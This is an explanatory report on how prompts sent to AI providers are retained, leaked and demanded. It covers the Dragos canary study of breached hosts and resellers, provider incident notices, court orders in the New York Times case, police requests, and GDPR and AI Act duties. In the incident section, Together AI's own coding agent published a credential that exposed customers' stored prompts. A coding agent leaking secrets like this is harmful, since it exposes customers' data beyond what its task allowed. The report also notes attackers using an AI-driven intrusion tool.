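Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" specific material with a short round of extra training. Zhang and colleagues tested several such methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. After unlearning with methods meant to preserve general ability, models still held on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. Storing the models' values less precisely, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge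 rather than removed it.

Preventing memorisation is more reliable. Google trained VaultGemma, a small model released in September 2025, with differential privacy applied to each passage of about 1,000 tokens. Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Providers competing for customers are unlikely to accept that loss across their main models.

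Opting out therefore mainly protects future data. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?*, turning training off also keeps stored chats out of new training runs, but Anthropic doesn't remove them from runs under way or from finished models. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out, and GitHub stops collecting data when the user opts out. A developer who discovers after a month that a personal plan has been sending the insurer's code for training should change the setting, delete the old sessions where possible, and replace any passwords they contained.

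The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies that obtained consumer data unlawfully delete the models and algorithms they built with it. Deleting a small, specialised model is practical. Before ordering a company to delete a general model that millions of people use, the FTC would have to weigh the harm to those whose data went into it against the disruption to everyone who depends on it.

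## How prompts leak through routers, resellers and breaches

A thief could steal the password in the insurer's configuration file much more easily by copying the request on its way to the model than by extracting the password from a trained model, which is unlikely to work. In 2026, a security company caught people copying requests this way.

Between July and November, the industrial security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique planted secret, and the researchers watched for anyone using it. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Hackers had broken into at least three companies that host models. People selling cheap access to models had read their customers' requests. One AI lab's systems had also opened links from prompts that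 the senders had marked as not to be stored.

### Why each secret was used only once

Security staff call planted secrets canaries. Dragos used passwords, web addresses and keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, as canaries. The keys worked, but they opened only empty accounts in which Dragos logged every action.

If the insurer sent the same fake key to ten hosting companies and somebody later tried to use it, the insurer would know only that at least one of the ten had leaked it. If it sent each company a different key, it could check its records to see which company had received that key. An AWS key is too long to guess, so anyone who tries it must have obtained it from the prompt or a copy. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that Dragos could trace each attempt to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

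Several companies may handle a request along its route. A router can pass it to a marketplace seller, which passes it to the company that runs the model. Each can see the whole prompt and response, as McDaniel (2026) points out in *Dragos Canary Study*.

To find out who was on each route, Dragos included in its requests the address of an image on its own servers. Any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. Dragos also sent slightly malformed requests. Each router wraps the error message it gets from the next company in its own error message, so the layers reveal the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

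### Break-ins at three hosting companies

The earliest of the three break-ins dates from mid-July, and none of the companies knew about theirs until Dragos told them. In the largest, attackers stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys.

Some of those keys came from requests that the hosting company had rejected before any model ran. Moore concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they entered the company's systems, though KBY Technologies notes that this interpretation is unconfirmed. If it is right, a retention setting couldn't have protected the requests, because the attacker had them before the company decided what to store. In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention (ZDR). *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked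 providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore as writing that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

The attackers tested some keys within hours. They listed stored files, searched for more passwords, and tried to create new users to keep their access. In all, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Almost immediately, someone used secrets from two of the hosting companies together from a single rented server, which suggests that one attacker had broken into both. On 1 November, that attacker began checking keys with ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for finding ways into computer systems.

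The hosting companies were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too. If the insurer's coding assistant had sent a real database password during one of those periods, the insurer might have had only hours to change it and would have received no warning.

ZDR still limits how much an intruder can take. Suppose the insurer sends 10,000 requests a day, and an attacker has full access to its provider's systems for two days. If the provider stores nothing, the attacker can copy 20,000 requests. If it keeps 30 days of logs and the attacker reaches them, the attacker can also copy the 300,000 logged requests, for a total of 320,000.

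### Sellers who read their customers' prompts

Open marketplaces for AI models send each request to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found that some sellers had collected prompts without a break-in by offering models cheaply, turning on ordinary request logging, and reading the requests they received.

These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. They opened the planted links and guessed at login pages by hand. One person, using a Mac on a home connection in France, typed in passwords from two prompts to try to log in to a test server as its administrator. McDaniel also describes a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which could change the model's answers without the customer knowing why.

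A customer can end up on such a marketplace without choosing it. Dragos found one router quietly forwarding some of its traffic there, and the operator told Dragos it had stopped. The insurer would have had no contract with the seller who received its prompt and no way to identify them. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Dragos*, some of the cheap capacity on these marketplaces runs on stolen keys, so a low price may mean another company is being billed.

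### Links opened weeks later

Dragos also studied an unnamed Chinese AI lab. Between July and October, the lab's systems fetched the planted links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models. For prompts marked "no data collection" or ZDR, the share was about two-thirds. The settings didn't stop the lab from reading these prompts. But a privacy setting can change which companies a router uses, so the higher share doesn't prove that the lab singled out private requests. The lab's systems also fetched links from prompts that Dragos sent to US companies that resell the lab's models.

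A program can fetch a link without anyone reading the prompt, but people were involved in one incident. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had by then given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy. The group may have been investigating Dragos's complaint, which would be a good reason to open the link but not to have kept it.

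| Time after the request | What Dragos recorded | Does it show that someone kept the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Within hours | Attackers tried stolen AWS keys | Only that the attackers did |
| Two or three days | Automated programs fetched planted links on a schedule | Yes, at least the link |
| 24 days | People opened a link posted in a workplace chat | Yes, at least the full link |
| More than two months | A large US provider fetched a link from a single request to its search service | Yes, at least the link |

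The last row, which Cornelißen reports, shows that late visits weren't limited to cheap hosts or Chinese companies. Two months is also longer than OpenAI's and Anthropic's normal 30-day limit for most API records. But Dragos doesn't name the provider, and a search service may store web addresses under separate rules.

Keeping only a link can still expose a lot, because many file-sharing services let anyone with the link open the document without a password. If the insurer's prompt contained such a link to a claims file, a program that fetched it would receive the whole file.

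### What the companies disclosed

OpenRouter, a large router, responded three days after Moore's report. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (OpenRouter, 2026) that it had removed three hosting companies and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one company's offer of one model. The researchers had flagged some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. It also notified all customers who might have been affected, and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

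Before the withdrawal, OpenRouter could have sent requests from a customer who asked for ZDR to any of those endpoints. It now plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously, check whether hosting companies forward requests to others, and require validation before it restores an endpoint's status. By 1 December it still hadn't named the three companies, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether they are the same three that hackers broke into.

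OpenRouter's customers also have to choose the right setting. Developers can set `provider.zdr` to true to use only zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints, or change `provider.data_collection` from its default, `allow`, to `deny`. Turning off training in the account settings rules out companies that train on prompts, but not companies that store them.

Three hosting companies have published accounts of their own incidents.

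| Company | Cause | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent published a credential that opened a private store of prompt samples | Three models, mainly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July 2026 |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was running without its full security protections | One DeepSeek model, reached through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November 2026 |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself | Some MiniMax requests; Novita gives no dates |

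Together AI's own coding agent exposed samples of customers' prompts. The company had collected the samples during routine software testing and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. While working on one of Together's public code projects, the agent added the credential for that repository to the public code. Someone used the credential to download the samples and search them for passwords and keys. The samples included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers, according to Faisal (2026) in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*. Together has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

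At Phala, the attacker could read requests while the server was processing them, so the attack, which lasted more than 18 days, didn't depend on any stored log. Zero data retention couldn't have prevented this kind of theft, but confidential computing might have if the customer's software had checked the server's protections before sending anything.

In another incident, which involved no attacker, requests from Novita's customers reached a company that the customers hadn't expected to receive them. Novita warned that third parties might have read or stored the content.

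MiniMax published its own notice on 24 November, saying that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including requests that OpenRouter had identified as ZDR. The system stored the addresses in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has switched it off on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the addresses from its logs. It found no sign that other parts of the prompts or responses had reached third parties. This resembles what Dragos saw at the unnamed Chinese lab, but Dragos hasn't identified that lab as MiniMax.

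MiniMax's explanation is plausible, because opening a link is one way to check whether it leads to malicious software. If it is correct, a safety system can cause a provider to break a promise about storage unintentionally. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious and told customers who had used three of them to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

### What the study can't show

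Because Dragos doesn't name the companies, most customers can't tell whether the findings apply to them. The insurer could ask its provider, but none of the three companies had known about its own break-in. The rate of leakage is also unknown. Many of the 2,000 routes may end at the same hosting company, so three break-ins could be a small or a large share of the companies tested.

The count of routes also gives a lot of weight to routers and low-price marketplaces. A model that a router offers through ten hosting companies adds ten routes, while a direct contract with the developer adds one, even if it carries far more business traffic. A study that weighted routes by the amount of customer data they carry might find a much lower share of leaks, or that a few large companies account for most of the exposure.

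In other ways, the study probably understates the problem. A planted key reveals a thief only if the thief tries it. Someone who copied prompts to learn a company's plans, or who recognised the keys as bait, would go undetected.

A route with no alarms may still have leaked, because a thief could have copied its traffic when none of Dragos's prompts were passing through. Two million prompts over 2,000 routes is an average of 1,000 per route. If Dragos had spread them evenly over four and a half months, a thief who copied everything on one route for a single hour would have had only about a one in four chance of catching at least one.

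Dragos says customers are least exposed when they go directly to the company that runs the model. This would remove the routers and sellers and leave one company with contractual duties to protect the insurer's data. Dragos's evidence doesn't show how much safer that is, because it can't rule out a break-in at a large provider, and Dragos recorded large US providers returning to planted links.

The insurer can also run a small version of the study itself by putting a fake AWS key in the project's configuration file. A coding assistant that reads the file will send the key along with everything else. Any attempt to use the key would show that someone had copied the file, though they might have copied it from a developer's laptop rather than the provider. McDaniel prefers to block secrets before they leave the laptop. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells software that does this, but the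 advice is sound because a thief can't get a password from the provider if the assistant never sent it.

### Leaks at the suppliers of larger companies

Customers who contract directly with a provider can still have their data exposed through the provider's suppliers. OpenAI used Mixpanel to analyse how people used its website for API developers. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had entered its systems and exported data about some of OpenAI's users. It gave OpenAI the affected dataset 16 days later, and OpenAI disclosed the incident the next day.

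According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data could include names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. It contained no prompts, responses, API usage data, passwords, keys or payment details. In December, OpenAI clarified that the incident also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, who had submitted support tickets or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing the security of its other suppliers.

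ZDR gives no protection here, because the stolen data described accounts rather than requests. OpenAI warned customers to expect convincing fake emails. A thief with this dataset would know which of the insurer's employees had an API account, along with the organisation's ID. The thief could pose as OpenAI in an email to one of them, quote the ID and ask them to sign in to fix a billing problem. If the employee signed in on a fake page, the thief might be able to create a key and open any files or conversations the insurer had stored.

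In a similar incident at Cursor in 2026, the stolen data included customers' content. According to Foma's (2026) note on Cursor's incident update, an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, and used it to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. Cursor could use these records for training because the developers hadn't turned on Privacy Mode.

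Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had unredacted credentials in those records. The attacker used those credentials to get into other online services and then into Cursor's internal systems. The attacker then planted a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in the cache that serves Cursor's marketplace. Up to 5,000 users could have received it during the roughly eleven hours it was available.

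## Legal demands for stored conversations

A court or a police force can order a provider to hand over stored conversations. Confidentiality clauses do not override such orders.

### The New York Times orders

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that it had copied millions of articles to build ChatGPT. Other news publishers brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York now handles them together. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeats their articles, which users' conversations could show. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the court also wanted to find out whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence.

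On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep and separately store all records of its models' output that it was due to erase. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but the order required it to keep deleted chats until the court decided otherwise. OpenAI said in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that it stored them in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

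The order didn't reach every customer, and the later order to hand over conversations reached fewer still.

| Account | Order to preserve deleted data, May 2025 | Order to hand over a sample, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Covered | Covered |
| ChatGPT Team, later renamed Business | Covered | Not affected |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Exempt | Not affected |
| API, ordinary terms | Covered | Not affected |
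| API with zero data retention (ZDR) | Exempt, because OpenAI had stored nothing | Not affected |

OpenAI appealed, and in autumn 2025 it reached an agreement with the publishers that ended its duty to keep new data as of 26 September. It still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

If the insurer's developer in London had pasted the renewal-date bug into a personal ChatGPT account in June 2025 and deleted the chat that evening, OpenAI would have kept the chat through the summer and could then have erased it. If a colleague in New York had done the same, OpenAI would have kept the deleted chat even after the agreement.

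The publishers also wanted to read conversations. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion, while the publishers say the original request was for 120 million. OpenAI proposed a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, then refused to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims and belonged to people outside the case.

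Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that Wang considered sufficient: reducing the number of conversations from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and a protective order that limits how the parties can use the evidence.

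Wang also reasoned that conversations containing none of the publishers' text could matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argued that ChatGPT almost never repeats articles, citing an expert who had found only 24 word-for-word instances in the 20 million conversations. That rate depends on counting the conversations that contain no articles, which supports Wang's reasoning.

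To remove identifying details, OpenAI made over 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, in the sample it delivered in December 2025. Wang called the sample unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. Fewer redactions make the evidence more useful but leave more clues about the people in it.

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't search its logs when it already had tools to do so, and that it kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order. They say these deletions forced OpenAI to replace over a million conversations chosen for the sample, and that a processing error led it to replace 731,402 more. Much of the supporting testimony is redacted in the public version of their motion. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex,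 *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026).

The replacements probably don't undermine OpenAI's figure for word-for-word copying. Even if the replaced conversations had contained copied passages at 100 times the rate in the rest of the sample, the total number of conversations with copied passages would have been under 250, or fewer than one in 80,000. The replacements matter more to the publishers' complaint that ChatGPT fetches their articles from the web and answers from them. The publishers say the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT does this.

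The demands have also grown. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). On 2 November, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the court still hadn't decided whether OpenAI's copying was fair use. Anthropic was also willing to hand over five million users' conversations in its own litigation, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

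Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argued that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data in the first place. His argument is too simple for consumer chat, because many people want to reopen old conversations, but it is stronger against records that users don't know about or have tried to delete.

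### Police and government requests

The publishers could demand records from OpenAI because it was their opponent in court. Police usually want records about somebody else, and in the United States the document they need depends on what they are asking for. OpenAI (2026) describes the main routes in its policy on government requests:

- **Subpoena or court order:** enough for non-content data, such as a user's name, email address, payment details and transaction history.
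- **Search warrant:** required for content, meaning the text and files a user sent and the model's replies. A judge has to approve it.
- **Emergency request:** OpenAI may disclose data without a court document if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury.
- **Preservation request:** OpenAI keeps an account's data for 90 days, and another 90 if asked, while the police apply for a warrant.

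A preservation request can save data that a provider would otherwise delete under a 30-day limit, but only if the police send it before the data is deleted.

In emergencies, OpenAI and Anthropic can both skip their usual notice to the user. OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so police there generally have to use Irish legal process or a treaty between governments.

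The table shows the number of requests each company received, with the number that led it to disclose data in brackets.

| Period | Company | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | OpenAI | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | OpenAI | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | OpenAI | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| January–June 2025 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
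| July–December 2025 | Anthropic | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the source of the 2026 figures, doesn't show how many requests led to disclosure. Both kinds of ordinary request to OpenAI grew about elevenfold in 18 months, but the numbers are still tiny for a service with over a billion weekly users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts. Anthropic received two content requests in that period and provided data for both, but two cases are too few to draw conclusions from.

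The table leaves out secret national security demands, which US law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic between 0 and 99 for all of 2024. The table also leaves out reports that providers send to the police on their own initiative.

In October 2025, Forbes reported on the first publicly known US warrant for ChatGPT data. Federal agents were investigating a website that shared child abuse material. Its suspected administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and passed on some of the prompts. The agents gave those prompts to OpenAI and asked for information about the account behind them. OpenAI supplied records, but the agents had already identified their suspect in other ways.

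This search started with the text and looked for the person, which only works if the provider has stored the text. OpenAI's 2026 policy requires enough information to identify an account unambiguously. An unusual prompt might be enough, but a common question would match thousands of people.

Private parties can also seek records through civil subpoenas. OpenAI (2026) accepts these from two California courts, and from other states' courts once a California court has recognised them. If the person seeking the data is suing the user, OpenAI may object unless that person has first tried to get it from the user. Anthropic likewise wants government agencies to request data directly from a business customer where possible.

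The insurer is therefore likely to face such demands itself. If it keeps its own logs, either for debugging or because a monitoring system such as Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) stores them in its cloud account, a court can order it to produce them. The insurer would at least know about the demand, understand the records and be able to contest it. Even with ZDR, the provider can still receive requests for names, payment details and other metadata.

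### Privilege and United States v. Heppner

US law protects some conversations even from a valid warrant. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between clients and lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit, mainly so that opponents can't read a lawyer's strategy. Before 2026, no court appears to have decided whether either protection covers what a criminal defendant writes to a chatbot.

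Bradley Heppner was under investigation for securities fraud and had received a grand jury subpoena when he asked Claude to analyse his legal position. His lawyers hadn't told him to do this. According to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026), FBI agents searched his home under a warrant and found about 31 documents recording these exchanges. He had later shared the exchanges with his lawyers, and he argued that the government couldn't read them.

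On 17 February 2026, Judge Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected Heppner's exchanges with Claude (Rakoff, 2026). Privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer. Rakoff also didn't consider the exchanges confidential, because Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed it to collect users' prompts, train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy.

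The confidentiality point matters most for other AI users and is also the easiest to challenge. Email providers reserve the right to scan messages and comply with court orders, yet people who email their lawyers don't normally lose privilege. If a provider's right to disclose data were enough to destroy confidentiality, much ordinary correspondence would be at risk. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and argue that it threatens the access to legal help that AI tools could offer. They ask whether a defendant who uses an AI translator to talk to a lawyer would also lose privilege.

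The result is easier to defend on the other grounds. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* compares Heppner's chats to a Google search, which doesn't become privileged when the user shows the results to a lawyer. Rakoff left room for a different outcome if a lawyer had directed the work. Claude might then have counted as the lawyer's agent, like an accountant a lawyer hires to explain a client's finances.

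A week earlier, in the civil case *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan had reached a different result and ruled that a woman's use of ChatGPT was protected as work product. She was representing herself, so she did not need a lawyer's direction, and the court treated ChatGPT as a tool, not a person to whom she had disclosed her thinking. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists questions that *Heppner* leaves open, including whether a lawyer's own use of AI is protected and whether a non-public AI tool would change the analysis.

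The FBI did not need Anthropic's servers to get Heppner's documents, so zero data retention would not have protected them. But the court relied partly on the provider's terms in deciding whether Heppner could expect confidentiality. A law firm whose commercial contract bans training on its data and limits disclosure would have a better argument than a client on a personal plan, though the court did not have to decide that question.

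### Duties to delete and duties to keep

European law gives companies reasons both to delete conversations and to store them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a specific purpose, and to delete or anonymise the data when that purpose ends. People can ask a company to erase their data, but it may refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

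An American court's order doesn't automatically count as such a requirement. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, although a company may have other lawful grounds for the transfer. A provider subject to both systems could break one law by obeying the other. Leaving European chats out of the data that OpenAI kept after September 2025 reduced that conflict.

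The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank patients for emergency care or screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices.

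The Act requires a record of events that would help identify risks and check how the system performed. For most systems it doesn't require every prompt to be stored word for word, so it is possible to comply with both laws.

When a company expects a lawsuit, it has to place relevant records under a litigation hold and keep them past the deletion dates in both schedules.

### A hospital with zero data retention

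Suppose a German hospital's emergency department uses software that reads a nurse's notes and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. A software company built the tool, which runs on the hospital's own servers and sends each request to an American provider's model under zero data retention (ZDR). The hospital is the controller under the GDPR, and the software company and the model provider handle patient data on its behalf. Under the AI Act, the software company must build in logging, and the hospital must keep the logs it controls.

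| Party | What it keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital: patient file | The nurse's notes, the urgency level and the treatment | Ten years after treatment, under German law |
| Hospital: AI log | Time, staff number, case number, software version, suggested urgency and whether the nurse changed it | At least six months, once the duty applies |
| Software company | Technical documentation, but no patient data | Ten years after the product goes on sale |
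| Model provider | Metadata and perhaps classifier results, but no notes or answers | Its own policy |

Even without zero data retention (ZDR), the hospital couldn't have relied on the model provider's records, because the provider keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days and the AI Act requires at least six months. The hospital can therefore still comply with the Act under ZDR, but it has to set up its own log before the first patient arrives.

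At 150 patients a day, six months of logs would contain about 27,000 entries. An entry with a case number is enough to find the notes in the patient file, which the hospital has to keep anyway. Storing the full text of every request would put 27,000 medical descriptions in a second system, and the hospital would have to justify that copy under the GDPR. The case number isn't enough when the software sends the model something that never reaches the file, such as instructions it adds to the notes. The hospital can keep one copy of each version of those instructions.

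In the fourth month, a patient whom the software rated as low priority sues. The hospital must keep that patient's log entries until the case ends, along with the software version and instructions in use on the day of the rating, but it can continue deleting other patients' entries on schedule. The patient's lawyer would get the evidence from the hospital. The model provider could confirm only that the hospital's account sent a request of a certain length at a certain time.

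If another patient asked the hospital to erase everything, the hospital could refuse to erase the patient file and any log entries still within the required retention period. It would have to delete copies it kept only for convenience, such as a test set its IT staff made from real notes.

### What regulators have done

The best-known European penalty over chatbot data no longer stands. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data after a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month and returned with clearer notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

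In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had trained on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, hadn't told people enough about how it used their data, hadn't reported the 2023 breach to the Garante and had no proper age checks. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

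The Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025 for processing users' data without a valid legal basis and failing to check their ages. Earlier that year it had blocked DeepSeek because it considered the company's answers about what data it collects and where it stores them inadequate.

In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent the text of Korean users' prompts, without their consent, to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, and the regulator told it to have the transferred prompts destroyed. The regulator had previously fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, over the 2023 bug, which affected 687 people in Korea.

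American authorities have mostly sought information so far. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots work and how they use or share personal information from conversations. OraCore's *OpenAI’s June 2026 push spans agents, payments, and legal heat* reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, with a subpoena that covers data retention.

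These actions all concerned consumer services. A business customer whose provider mishandled personal data would find it harder to direct a regulator to the provider alone, because the GDPR makes the customer, as controller, responsible for choosing a processor that offers sufficient guarantees. If the hospital's ZDR setting turned out to be off for one project, the German regulator would probably write to the hospital first.

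## Whether usage data gives AI companies power over their customers

AI providers always have access to their records of customers' usage, and they also develop their own products. In July 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, warned businesses that they "pay for intelligence twice", first with money and then with the know-how they have to reveal. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports a similar warning from Alex Karp of Palantir, a data-analysis company. Both men's companies sell alternatives to buying directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they stand to gain if businesses heed the warnings.

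The argument that usage data gives providers power over their customers rests on four claims:

1. The provider sees what its customers build and which of those uses succeed.
2. It may act on that knowledge, and it is able to.
3. The knowledge gives it an advantage that rivals can't get in another way.
4. Customers can't easily leave.

The argument holds only if all four conditions are met. A provider gains little from knowledge that every rival already has, and it has good reason to behave well if its customers could leave within a week.

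### What a provider learns about success

The invented example of the insurer's September showed how much a provider can infer without storing prompts, including a new line of pet insurance and its probable launch date. The provider has a harder time telling whether that product succeeds, because it mostly has the insurer's spending to go on. If the insurer moves claims triage from a few test requests to round-the-clock traffic and keeps paying for a year, the insurer presumably finds the tool worthwhile. But the provider doesn't learn whether the triage was accurate, policyholders complained or the insurer made money.

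An AI provider can learn more by comparing customers. If 30 insurers all move claims triage from a trial to daily use within six months, the provider has evidence that using AI for triage works across the industry, which no single insurer could get from its own records.

What an AI provider can see also depends on whose software the customer uses. When a developer works in Claude Code, Anthropic runs both the assistant and the model, and can see whether the developer approved a change. When the same developer uses a Claude model inside Cursor, Cursor knows whether the developer kept the suggestion, while Anthropic mainly sees the requests that follow. A company like Cursor may therefore know more than its model supplier about what works, which gives the supplier a reason to build its own assistant.

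### What the contracts forbid and what they leave open

OpenAI and Anthropic collect anonymised metadata from business customers to improve their products, according to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* adds that neither company uses this metadata to train models, and that OpenAI collects it "to better understand how our services are used". A company can also use its understanding of how customers use its service to decide what to sell next.

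| Information | What restricts the provider | What appears to stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | OpenAI may not use them to develop or improve its services without consent. Anthropic may not train on them and must keep them confidential | Safety work, and anything the customer opts into |
| Project names, schemas, support requests | Possibly the confidentiality clause | OpenAI classes schemas and support requests as system data, outside its promise about content |
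| Request volumes, timing and spending | Very little | Sales, pricing and product planning |
| Patterns across many customers | Anthropic's promise not to examine any one customer in this kind of research | Publishing the patterns, and choosing what to build |
| Feedback | Almost nothing | Almost any use |

OpenAI's *Your data* describes system data as information used "to manage and operate the services". That description does not rule out other purposes. Anthropic goes further for its bulk analysis, and promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that its research runs focus on broad patterns and never analyse a specific customer's behaviour.

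Confidentiality clauses may protect more than the clauses about content. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI may use a customer's confidential information only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations. The definition covers any business information that the customer discloses and OpenAI should reasonably understand to be confidential. The project name "pet-quote" could qualify. A count of requests less clearly does, because OpenAI's own systems produce it and the insurer arguably never disclosed it.

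Enforcing the clause would be difficult. It doesn't apply to anything that OpenAI develops independently, so if OpenAI launched a tool for quoting pet insurance, it could say that its own staff came up with the idea. The insurer would have to prove otherwise from records that OpenAI holds. The agreement also requires binding arbitration for most disputes, and arbitration is usually private, so the lack of public court cases about such copying is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

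The contracts do restrict customers from competing with the AI companies. OpenAI bars customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI models, apart from classifiers and similar tools that they keep for themselves. Anthropic's restriction is wider. A May 2026 copy of its terms, in ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*, forbids customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service" without approval, and doesn't define "competing". If the insurer sold its claims assistant to smaller insurers and Anthropic later launched its own, the insurer's unchanged product might fall under the ban. Anthropic would have little reason to enforce the clause so harshly against a paying customer, but the insurer would be relying on it not to.

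### Providers that compete with their own customers

Coding is the clearest case. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf were selling access to Claude models when Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's bulk analysis of 2024 chats had already shown that programming was among the most common uses of Claude.

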